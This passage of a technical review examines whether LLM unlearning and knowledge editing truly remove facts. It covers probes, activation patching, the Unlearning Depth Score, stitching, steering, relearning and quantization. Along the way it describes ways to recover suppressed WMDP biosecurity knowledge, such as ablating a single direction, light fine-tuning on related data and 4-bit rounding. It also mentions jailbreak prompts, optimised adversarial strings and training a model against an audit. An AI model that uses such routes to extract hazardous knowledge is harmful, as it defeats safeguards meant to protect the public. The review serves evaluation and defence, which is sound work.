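|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.650 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.303 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| ELM | 0.242 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.460 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.25. RMU and ELM had removed nearly everything according to the letter probe, but the option probe still found a good deal. One possible explanation is that a model can recognise a correct statement but fail to link it to the letter A, B, C or D. Another is that correct options in multiple-choice tests often differ from wrong ones in length or style, and a probe could learn to detect those differences without using any biology knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi also trained probes on shuffled labels, which scored 0.23 to 0.28. That rules out simple overfitting but not cues in the wording, and WMDP has no retrained reference model that would show how much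 such cues raise the score.

A probe can also generate an answer as text. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replace the model's final matrix with a new one trained separately for each layer. Their paper shares the title *Do LLMs Really Forget?* with the 2025 work on inferring forgotten facts. They train the matrices on part of the forget set and test them on the rest. The correct answer to one question about a BBC news article is 2005. An NPO model answered 2004 and a SimNPO model answered 2000, but the matrices trained on layer 28 of each model produced 2005. RMU had done well against linear probes but leaked severely under this test.

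Training on the forget set raises the same problem as retraining the model itself, so a fair result would have to recover more knowledge than the same procedure extracts from the retrained reference model.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* also proves that information can be present in the stream without affecting the output. If moving the stream along some direction $v$ adds the same number to every logit, the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. For example, two tokens with logits 2 and 0 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits 7 and 5. A model could therefore encode the forbidden answer along $v$ without changing its output.

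Let $\varepsilon$ measure how unequally a step along $v$ changes the logits, $S$ be the secret answer, and $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for that answer. Under simplifying assumptions about noise, the paper derives

$$I(S;\text{output})\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S),\qquad I(S;\text{stream})\ge\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out the positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$. The first bound reaches zero when $\varepsilon$ does, while the second doesn't depend on the final matrix. Together, the bounds prove that such a model can exist, but not that unlearning produces one. They also explain why a successful probe doesn't show that the model can use the information.

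### The Unlearning Depth Score

Activation patching directly tests whether a model can use the information in a set of activations, by passing them through the layers of a working model. McGrath and colleagues moved activations between two runs of one model. Activations can also be moved between a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number or size of the layers. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee and colleagues use patching between models to calculate an Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which runs from 0 when the knowledge is intact to 1 when no more of it remains than in a model that never had it.

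The method uses three models: the original, the retrained reference and the unlearned one. The tester feeds in a question and its true answer, then records the log-probability the original model assigns to each token of the key phrase, such as "historical fiction". Supplying the answer lets the tester score every token in one pass and avoids the randomness of generated text.

The first stage finds out where the original model carries the fact. At one layer $l$, the tester replaces the original's residual stream with the reference model's, at the positions that predict the answer tokens. The original's remaining layers then run as usual. If $s_t$ is the normal log-probability of the $t$-th of $T$ answer tokens, and $s_{t,l}^{\text{ref}}$ is its value after this replacement, the average drop is

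$$\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t-s_{t,l}^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

A large drop means that, at this layer, the original model's stream carried information about the answer that the reference model's stream lacks. Only layers with a drop above 0.05 count towards the score.

In the second stage, the tester repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which gives $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning removed the fact from the stream, these activations should do as much damage as the reference's. If the fact is still there, the original model can read it and the drop is small. The layer erasure ratio compares the two drops:

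$$\text{LER}_l=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Clipping sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The score for one question is the average of these ratios, weighted by how much each layer mattered in the first stage:

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}\,\text{LER}_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}$$

The model's score is the average over all the questions. Here is an invented example for a single question:

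| Layer | Drop with the reference's activations | Drop with the unlearned model's activations | Erasure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | not counted |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 (clipped from 1.5) |

The weighted sum is 0.40 × 0.25 + 1.00 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.00, and the weights add up to 2.00, so the UDS is 0.5. The knowledge appears to be gone from the unlearned model's activations at layer 15, but the activations at layers 8 and 12 still contain most of what the original model needs to produce the answer.

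Lee and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a model that had unlearned through DPO with refusals, where the answer was "historical fiction". At layer 11, the reference's activations lowered the average log-probability by 0.838, which more than halves the probability of a typical token. The unlearned model's activations lowered it by only 0.088, or about 8% in probability. The same layer looked completely erased under the logit lens. Over all the layers, the erasure score was 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with UDS. The two methods agreed only at the last layer, where no later layers remain to decode a shifted vector.

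### How far to trust the score

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other measures, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 TOFU authors. The first test, faithfulness, used 30 models trained on data that included those authors and 30 trained on data that didn't. UDS correctly ranked 97.1% of the pairs made up of one model from each group, a faithfulness score of 0.971. TOFU's truth ratio scored 0.947, the logit lens 0.927 and wording overlap 0.722. This test checks whether a measure can tell if a model learned the facts in the first place, so it is weak evidence of how well the measure detects knowledge that unlearning has hidden.

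The 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods, were for a second test, which measured how stable each score is under compression and brief retraining. The retraining part uses the control already described, in which the reference model gets the same training. If a score changes by $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ in the unlearned model and by $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the reference, its stability is

$$R=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}-\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}$$

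A measure does well if its scores for the unlearned and reference models change by similar amounts during retraining. UDS scored 0.900, the truth ratio 0.234 and wording overlap 0.203. Wording overlap scored low because the unlearned models regained the right answers much faster than the reference model learned them. A stable score is useful because it already reflects the knowledge before retraining brings it out.

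UDS also rose with the share of the forget set left out of a model's training, from 0.153 at 10% to 0.496 at 50% and 1.000 at 100%. Only the last value follows from the definition. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the 30 models with knowledge of the authors from the 30 without it. When the researchers picked the best run of each method by ordinary measures, only two of the eight methods scored above that threshold. Those below it included SimNPO (0.739), RMU (0.667), NPO (0.619) and gradient difference (0.515).

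An average score can hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on questions about names, book titles and biographical details. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to say "I don't know" changes deeper layers for yes-or-no questions because it partly contradicts an answer like "Yes", whereas it has no connection with a book title.

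The main practical obstacle is that the full score needs a retrained reference model, which rarely exists outside benchmarks such as TOFU. Without one, a tester can skip the first stage and average the drops caused by the unlearned model's activations. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (a correlation of 0.994). However, the average has no fixed scale, so a tester can use it to compare how much two models have forgotten but not to judge whether either has forgotten enough.

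UDS also measures what reaches the answer's position, not what the weights contain. If an edit stops a fact from getting there, or masks it with noise as RMU does, the score can be high while untouched layers still hold the fact. Because of the clipping, a badly corrupted stream also scores the same as one that perfectly matches the reference.

### Giving an unlearned model the original's activations

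UDS runs the unlearned model's activations through the original model's later layers. Sharma and Trivedi did the reverse, which tests what the unlearned model's own later layers can still do. Their method, cross-checkpoint activation stitching, runs the original model on the question up to a chosen layer. It then copies the entire residual stream at every position into the unlearned model, which finishes the computation with its own weights. They also restored particular layers of the unlearned model to their original weights.

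Counting the first layer as 1, RMU had changed layers 6 to 8 of Zephyr-7B and ELM had changed layers 5 to 8. The researchers' SimNPO model had changed throughout. These are the results on all 1,273 biosecurity questions, where the original model scores 0.650:

| Unlearned model | Accuracy before | Layers restored | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.303 | 6 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.303 | 7 | 0.62 |
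| RMU | 0.303 | 8 | 0.47 |
| ELM | 0.242 | 6 and 7 | 0.60 |
| ELM | 0.242 | 7 and 8 | 0.64 |
| SimNPO | 0.460 | Best single layer | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.460 | Eight neighbouring layers, starting at 6 to 11 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

In the first row, layers 7 and 8 still have their edited weights. If RMU had erased essential facts from them, restoring layer 6 could not have brought back nearly all the accuracy. By the same reasoning, the second row shows that RMU did not erase essential facts from layer 6. Inserting any one of RMU's edited layers into the original model also barely changed its accuracy, which stayed at 0.64 to 0.66. Accuracy fell to 0.30 only when all three were inserted. The three layers therefore seem to produce the disruption together, and none of them had held essential knowledge.

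SimNPO is harder to undo this way because its changes are spread over about eight to ten layers. But it also suppressed much less to begin with, so being harder to undo doesn't make it the safer model.

One objection to these recoveries is that the original model knows the answers, and its activations may simply carry them into the unlearned model. To check, Sharma and Trivedi gave the two models the same question with the options in different orders, so the right answer might be B for the unlearned model and D for the original. They then copied the original's activations into the unlearned model and looked at which letter it chose.

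With the original model's activations copied in after layer 6, the RMU model chose the letter that was correct for the original's version of the question 60.6% of the time and the letter that was correct for its own version 12.6% of the time. ELM and SimNPO gave similar results at later layers. The researchers conclude that the recovered answer comes from the original model's activations.

The control can't show how much of the processing the original model had already done before its activations were copied. Copying the stream at every position overwrites the unlearned model's own record of the question, including the order of its options. The combined model would therefore choose the original's letter even if the copied activations contained only the question and the later layers looked up the answer. In the RMU and ELM models, all the layers after layer 8 still have their original weights.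 When the researchers copied only the last position or the last five, leaving the unlearned model to process the rest of the question, accuracy didn't improve for RMU or ELM. Whether the copied activations contained the answer or only the question, the recovery depends on how the original model processed the question, so it can't show what the unlearned model could do alone.

### Recovery without the original model

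Sharma and Trivedi used a change to the unlearned model's activations that contained no answers and didn't come from the original model. They averaged the unlearned model's activations on biosecurity questions, subtracted the average on general-knowledge questions, and removed the resulting direction from the residual stream at one layer. They tested this on 891 questions they hadn't used to calculate the direction.

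| Model | Biosecurity before | Biosecurity after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.310 | 0.489 | 0.555 | 0.564 |
| ELM | 0.241 | 0.394 | 0.474 | 0.498 |

If the original model's accuracy on these questions was also about 0.65, the procedure restored roughly half of what RMU had suppressed and more than a third of what ELM had. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. A single direction couldn't have supplied the answers, so the weights of both models must still have held part of the knowledge. The same reasoning applied when researchers cleared RMU's junk directions, but that recovery needed the original model, while anyone with the unlearned weights could do this one. The result also indicates that at least some of ELM's effect is suppression, whereas its probe results had fitted both removal and suppression. The knowledge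 that didn't return could be gone, or it could need a different correction.

Activation steering means adding or removing a direction while a model runs. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that compares the model's activations for a question about a subject and for the same question with the subject's identity removed. Adding the difference to the stream pushes the model towards whatever it still associates with that subject. As in Xiang and colleagues' multilingual experiment, the direction must contain no information about the answers for a successful recovery to show that the model kept the knowledge.

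### Old answers in the attention heads

ROME and MEMIT leave the weights of attention heads unchanged. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how these heads contribute to what they call superficial editing. A superficially edited model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. If an edit has changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to another language, the added text might be "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" Other added texts repeat the old answer or quote a Wikipedia summary of it.

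With the Wikipedia text at the start of the prompt, Llama-3-8B returned to the old answer in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55% after ROME and 53% after MEMIT. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases where at least one edited model had already reverted, so these percentages don't measure how often edits fail in general. The Wikipedia text also contains the old answer, so the model may partly be copying it from the prompt.

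To find the mechanism, they patched activations from the run with the added text into the run without it. Replacing the residual stream at the last position in the late layers made the old answer more probable than the new one. The logit lens showed that some late attention layers increased support for the old answer, while the MLP layers reduced it. For ROME on Llama-3-8B, switching off the attention heads that most strongly favoured the old answer lowered its probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more probable, so something besides these heads must also support it.

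A head's output matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of patterns, $W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each pattern adds the vector $u_i$ to the stream by an amount that depends on how closely the input matches $v_i$. In several heads, the few most important vectors together decoded to the old answer far more often than to the new one. Removing the top 10% of these vectors lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

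Xie and colleagues applied the same analysis to unlearning in a smaller experiment. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 50 targets, one at a time. They kept only the questions that the unlearned model declined to answer on their own but answered correctly when followed by an automatically optimised string of text, which left 50 questions about 26 targets. Some attention heads, mostly in the late layers, still favoured the old answer. Removing the top 5% of their vectors lowered the probability of the answer's first token from 54% to 35%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29%.

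The experiment used only questions whose answers could be recovered, so it doesn't measure how often unlearning fails. Removing vectors chosen because they support an answer would probably lower that answer's probability even in a model that had never unlearned anything. The experiment does show which route the recovered answer takes, and that this route still worked after gradient ascent had adjusted the whole model.

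### Do internal traces predict recovery?

A trace in the activations matters most if it means that someone can recover the knowledge. Running every known attack on every model is expensive, so several groups have looked for internal measurements that predict the outcome. *The Geometry of Ignorance* begins with the idea that a model's activations shift in a consistent direction when a question names something it knows. For question $i$, Peleg and colleagues calculate

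$$\Delta v_i=h(\text{question }i)-h(\text{question }i\text{ with the subject made anonymous})$$

where $h$ is the average activation at one layer. If these differences point in similar directions, the researchers take this as a sign of knowledge. If they scatter, which the paper calls fragmentation, they take it as a sign of ignorance. One of their measures divides the questions into ten groups, averages the direction in each, and calculates the mean squared distance between the averages.

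In all ten models tested, questions about Harry Potter produced less fragmented vectors than questions about TOFU's invented authors, which the models had never seen. This comparison may exaggerate how well the method detects ignorance. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions cover at least five unrelated authors, because TOFU has only 20 questions per author. Vectors for questions about five unrelated people could scatter even in a model that knew them all.

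Peleg and colleagues then used five methods to make three models unlearn three subjects, and tried several ways of recovering the knowledge. Models with more fragmented vectors leaked less when the prompt included worked examples (a correlation of −0.51), but this result is less useful than it looks because worked examples recovered almost nothing from any model. For attacks that optimised a string of text or steered the activations, related measures of scatter were positively correlated with recovery (0.45 and 0.48). Peleg and colleagues suggest that scattered vectors may offer these attacks more directions to exploit, but they didn't test this. Since more fragmentation can go with either less or more recovery, depending on the attack, a fragmentation score can't certify a model as safe.

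Other internal measures have given more consistent results. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much identifiable information about the forget set remains in a model's representations, and finds that this estimate correlates positively with attack success, with values such as 0.60 and 0.71. Song and colleagues tested more directly whether an internal measure predicts recovery. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors, asked about others, and gave the reference model the same training. Models with the authors' names more accessible in their middle layers tended to recover more knowledge than the reference did (a correlation of 0.35) and to need fewer training steps (−0.70).

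The same measure couldn't predict which facts would return. The version the researchers had fixed in advance identified the recovering facts with an accuracy of 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that unlearning mostly disables a retrieval route shared by many facts, so training on a few authors restores it for the rest. If so, a developer could use an internal audit to learn that a model is fragile, but not to assure a particular person that their record is gone.

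It might seem natural to train models to score well on such an audit. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for names that the Jacobian lens could read. The strongest penalty lowered the audit score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of held-out answers that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. UDS, which the training didn't target, hardly moved (0.75 and 0.76). In other models, UDS agreed well with the outcome of retraining:

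| Model | UDS | Held-out answers that returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, low-scoring runs | 0.34 | 80% |
| Gradient difference, high-scoring runs | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, low-scoring runs | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, high-scoring runs | 0.99 | 0% |

The last row eases the concern that RMU's noise could produce a high UDS while leaving the knowledge easy to recover, at least for this amount of retraining on invented authors. Training against an internal reader doesn't always backfire either. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains the model against decoders at several layers, and the decoders keep learning as the model changes, so the model can't succeed just by evading one fixed decoder. On the BBC news articles, its model recovered 61% less verbatim text after retraining than a model trained with a method designed to resist retraining, though only 19% less knowledge of the content.

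## Does light retraining or compression bring the knowledge back?

Most of the recovery tests so far leave the unlearned model's weights unchanged. In a relearning test, the tester changes them by briefly fine-tuning the model, then asks the forgotten questions again. Relearning can also happen by accident, because people who download a published model often fine-tune it for their own purposes. Compression is even more common. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes rounding the weights to 4 bits as the standard last step before release, because it cuts the memory a model needs to a quarter.

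### Training on some facts, testing on others

The simplest relearning test retrains the model on the forget set. *BLADE* (2026) does this with TOFU, and reports that both its own method and a competing one, PDU, did worse after one pass of retraining on the deleted authors. Because the retraining data includes the answers, the result mixes recovered knowledge with newly learned knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by retraining the unlearned model on four fifths of the forgotten facts (628) and testing it on the rest (157). The facts are independent, so someone who knew all but one of them would have no realistic way to work out the last. For example, they might retrain the model on the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and test it on the year Pac-Man came out. A model that answers the test question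 correctly either still had the fact in its weights or guessed.

Retraining on some facts can bring back others because unlearning acted on all of them together. If unlearning worked by making the model less likely to output dates in general, then training it to output some dates should make it more likely to output the others too.

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of information. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

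$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had fully removed the date, the final weights would be no different in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, but high accuracy on the held-out facts shows that it is above zero.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B. Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and 785 WMDP questions that remained after they filtered out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth paired invented names with random birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and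 tested with multiple-choice questions, and in the main comparison they used only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Their score is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For the facts from original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate counts correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70% after retraining, which is about 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was high again after retraining.

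For the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for gradient difference and wrong-answer training fell below 35%. A model that had never been taught the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate under 35% is close to what a model that never learned them would show, so these two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, would overstate how well unlearning works in general.

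Results from one dataset can't settle that question. In Song and colleagues' retraining tests, which also used facts learned by fine-tuning, most held-out answers returned in some models unlearned with gradient difference and almost none returned in others.

Small flaws in the data can distort such a test. In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten information. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names. Most of the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training then disappeared.

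They also built a case in which they knew which layers held the facts. They taught the model the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half and ran gradient difference on the second, so unlearning could suppress the facts but couldn't remove them from the layers that had learned them. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model had to stop giving some people's birth years while still giving everyone else's. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy back to 83%.

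This is good evidence that a localized edit can fail when the knowledge is in layers it doesn't change. Guo and colleagues had the same concern when they aimed their edits at the lookup layers. But the test would probably miss some kinds of suppression. Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on some facts might not bring back the others if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model.

### How related the training data must be

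Someone trying to recover a deleted fact may not have other items from the forget set. So in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested retraining on data ranging from part of the forget set to general public information.

The TOFU experiment used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, forget ten invented authors. The researchers then chose one book by each author and retrained the model on text that never mentioned it. Before unlearning, the model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by one of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Afterwards it gave the title as "Tensor Law". Retraining on questions that mentioned only another of his books, *Promise by the Seine*, brought back *Le Petit Sultan*. A model that had never seen the title would be very unlikely to produce it. After light unlearning, retraining recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the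 time. The success rate fell as unlearning went further, and more retraining didn't always raise it.

Another experiment used text from outside the forget set. Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They retrained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4, that contained none of the excerpt. The test gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages and measured how closely its continuation matched the real one:

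| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on general facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The original model scored 0.84. Facts about the characters don't contain the novel's sentences, so this recovery is hard to explain as new learning.

To study the cause, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" became more probable too, although it never appeared after "Anthony" in the retraining data. The effect depended on how often the pair had occurred in the original lists:

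| Amount of retraining | Pair occurred once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Longer | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Longest | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO make each token of a forbidden text less probable, but they can leave the associations between tokens in place. Once retraining makes the first part of the text likely again, the model may produce the rest. Similarly, in repeated sampling, one revealing token often leads to the whole answer. The pair never came back when the model had seen it only once, so retraining may not restore such associations, at least in this simple setting.

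Retraining on text without "Anthony" sometimes brought back the pair too. This happened 20% of the time with lists of female names and 9% of the time with gibberish, compared with 100% for English lists ending in "Anthony".

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) questions an earlier finding from the BLUR benchmark that text on a closely related subject restores the most knowledge. BLUR trained for one pass over each dataset, and the datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of training steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as text about Harry Potter. However, they measured recovery by how much wording the answers shared with the original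 model's answers, and that score can rise when a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again.

Their own TOFU experiment used a stricter test. The model had to give a forgotten author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. It was retrained either on other questions about the same authors or on questions that asked for different authors' full names in nearly the same sentence form as the test. The second set restored more names under all three unlearning methods tested. In one case, gradient ascent had gone far enough that retraining on the first set recovered no names, but a small amount of training on the second set recovered some.

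This is surprising because the first set contains the missing names. For example, it includes a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer repeats his name. But this trains the model to produce the birthplace from the name, while the test requires the name from the birthplace. The reversal curse may therefore explain part of the difference that Yoon and colleagues attribute to sentence form.

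In the same experiments, gradient ascent and similar methods made stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" much less probable but affected the name itself less. Training on other authors makes the stock phrase probable again, and the model can then produce the name. Edits trained on one rigid wording may therefore leave the fact largely intact.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why harmless text can have this effect. A training step on one text also changes the probabilities of others, and it may raise the probability of the forgotten answer more than those of its alternatives. The analysis covers only knowledge that a model learned by fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain the recovery of facts from original training.

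Results with unrelated text are mixed. *Beyond Forgetting* found that retraining on a few samples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the WMDP knowledge that RMU-like methods had suppressed, while unrelated samples did not. Retraining on one WMDP subject also restored knowledge of another, so the related text can be about a different subject. This fits the idea that unlearning disables a route that many facts share.

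### How rounding can undo an edit

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. It adds no data at all, so a recovery can't come from new teaching. In a simple version with $N$ bits, each weight $w$ in a group becomes

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between neighbouring values. If the largest weight in the group is 200, the gap is 200/8 = 25 with 4 bits and 200/128, or about 1.56, with 8 bits. (Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter.)

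Suppose unlearning raises two weights by 3 each:

| Weight | Exact value | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before unlearning | 40 | 50 | 40.6 |
| First, after unlearning | 43 | 50 | 43.8 |
| Second, before unlearning | 37 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Second, after unlearning | 40 | 50 | 40.6 |

With 4 bits, the first weight rounds to 50 with or without the edit. The second weight lies near a boundary, so the same edit moves its rounded value by 25. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 3 has a 3/25 chance of crossing one, so 88% of the weights round to the same value as they would have without unlearning. With 8 bits, both edits remain almost unchanged.

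In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute their results to how little the weights change under unlearning methods that protect other knowledge. After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the rounded original. The match is not exact because a few weights cross a rounding boundary. Rounding moves these weights much further than the edit did, so it replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones.

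The experiments used the news articles and Harry Potter books from MUSE. Zhang and colleagues also quantized the original and retrained reference models. The results here are for the books and are percentages of shared wording. The "close to original" term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set near their old values.

| Model | Continuing passages, full precision | Continuing passages, 4-bit | Answering questions, full precision | Answering questions, 4-bit |
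|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent, close to original | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO, close to original | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |

Rounding slightly lowered the reference model's scores, so compression doesn't generally make models better at reciting these books. The third row therefore shows real recovery, with a score of 75.6 that is about 86% of the way from the rounded reference (13.6) to the rounded original (85.3). The model unlearned with gradient difference recited much less of the text word for word, but its score on questions still returned almost to that of the rounded original.

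Zhang and colleagues report that, on average across both datasets and the unlearning methods that protect other knowledge, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The second figure needs a baseline because a model that knew nothing of the books would still get about two thirds of the original model's score on questions about them. After rounding, the reference model scored 24.1 and the original 36.8.

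Rounding to 8 bits changed little, as the example suggests. On the news articles, two more sophisticated 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave results similar to simple rounding. After plain gradient ascent, the model scored zero on both the forgotten and the retained material, and the score on forgotten material stayed at zero throughout compression, so the method only seemed to resist it.

Newer models showed a smaller effect. Sadhu and colleagues tested 4-bit rounding on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after unlearning WMDP biosecurity questions. When rounding reversed some of the unlearning, accuracy rose by at most about 7 percentage points, and the pattern was similar on Qwen-3-8B. With many other methods, compression reversed nothing because unlearning had barely changed the model. In a wider set of experiments, unlearning with preference-based methods and methods that restrict the direction of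 updates had lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average.

One might expect an edit to a few layers to survive rounding better, since it concentrates the change in fewer weights. Sadhu and colleagues calculate how far this helps. If unlearning may raise the loss on retained data by at most $\epsilon$, and $F$ measures how sensitive that loss is to a typical weight, then changing $n$ weights allows each to move by about

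$$\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{nF}}$$

When unlearning edits all eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, each weight can move an estimated 1/380 of the smallest rounding gap. A localized version of gradient ascent changed only layers 14 to 16, about 6.6% of the weights. With the same sensitivity, each of those weights can move about four times as far, which is still only roughly a hundredth of the gap. The model edited this way regained 2.7 points after rounding. Confining an edit to a few layers therefore doesn't by itself protect it from compression.

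### Knowledge that only retraining brings back

Compression doesn't always undo unlearning, and in some models prompting doesn't either. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 consecutive deletion requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. It stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding and was at most 0.03% with paraphrased questions, five worked examples or a jailbreak prompt. Retraining on the forget set brought it back to 78.2%.

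They then varied the source and amount of retraining data. The amounts are percentages of the forget set's size:

| Amount of retraining data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as suppressed knowledge that prompt changes cannot reach. The right-hand column partly supports them, because unrelated data can't have supplied the contents of the forget set. But they classify the model as having collapsed on retained material too. A model that has lost the ability to write normal text will fail every prompt, whatever its weights still contain, and training on almost any text could restore that ability. Some of the recovered accuracy may reflect general skill at predicting abstracts and code. A reference model retrained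 without the forget set would show how much, but this comparison didn't include one.

The experiment shows that failed prompts and failed compression attacks are weak evidence that the knowledge was removed when the model is badly damaged. Failed retraining can also be misleading. With larger training steps, gradient ascent damaged Yi-6B so badly that retraining on the entire forget set raised its accuracy on that set to only 2.1%, and its accuracy on retained material was 1.8%. The same contrast appeared in the newer Qwen3-14B, where retraining raised forget-set accuracy from 48.4% to 77.0% after moderate unlearning, but only from 2.3% to 4.5% after harsher unlearning.

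A developer wants the knowledge to stay gone while the rest of the model keeps working. Xu and colleagues came closest by combining gradient difference with WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. In one run, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on retained material had also dropped substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They tested WAGLE only against retraining on retained or unrelated data. In their main experiments with other methods, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so a tester with a few deleted examples might recover more of the knowledge here too.

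### Controls for a relearning test

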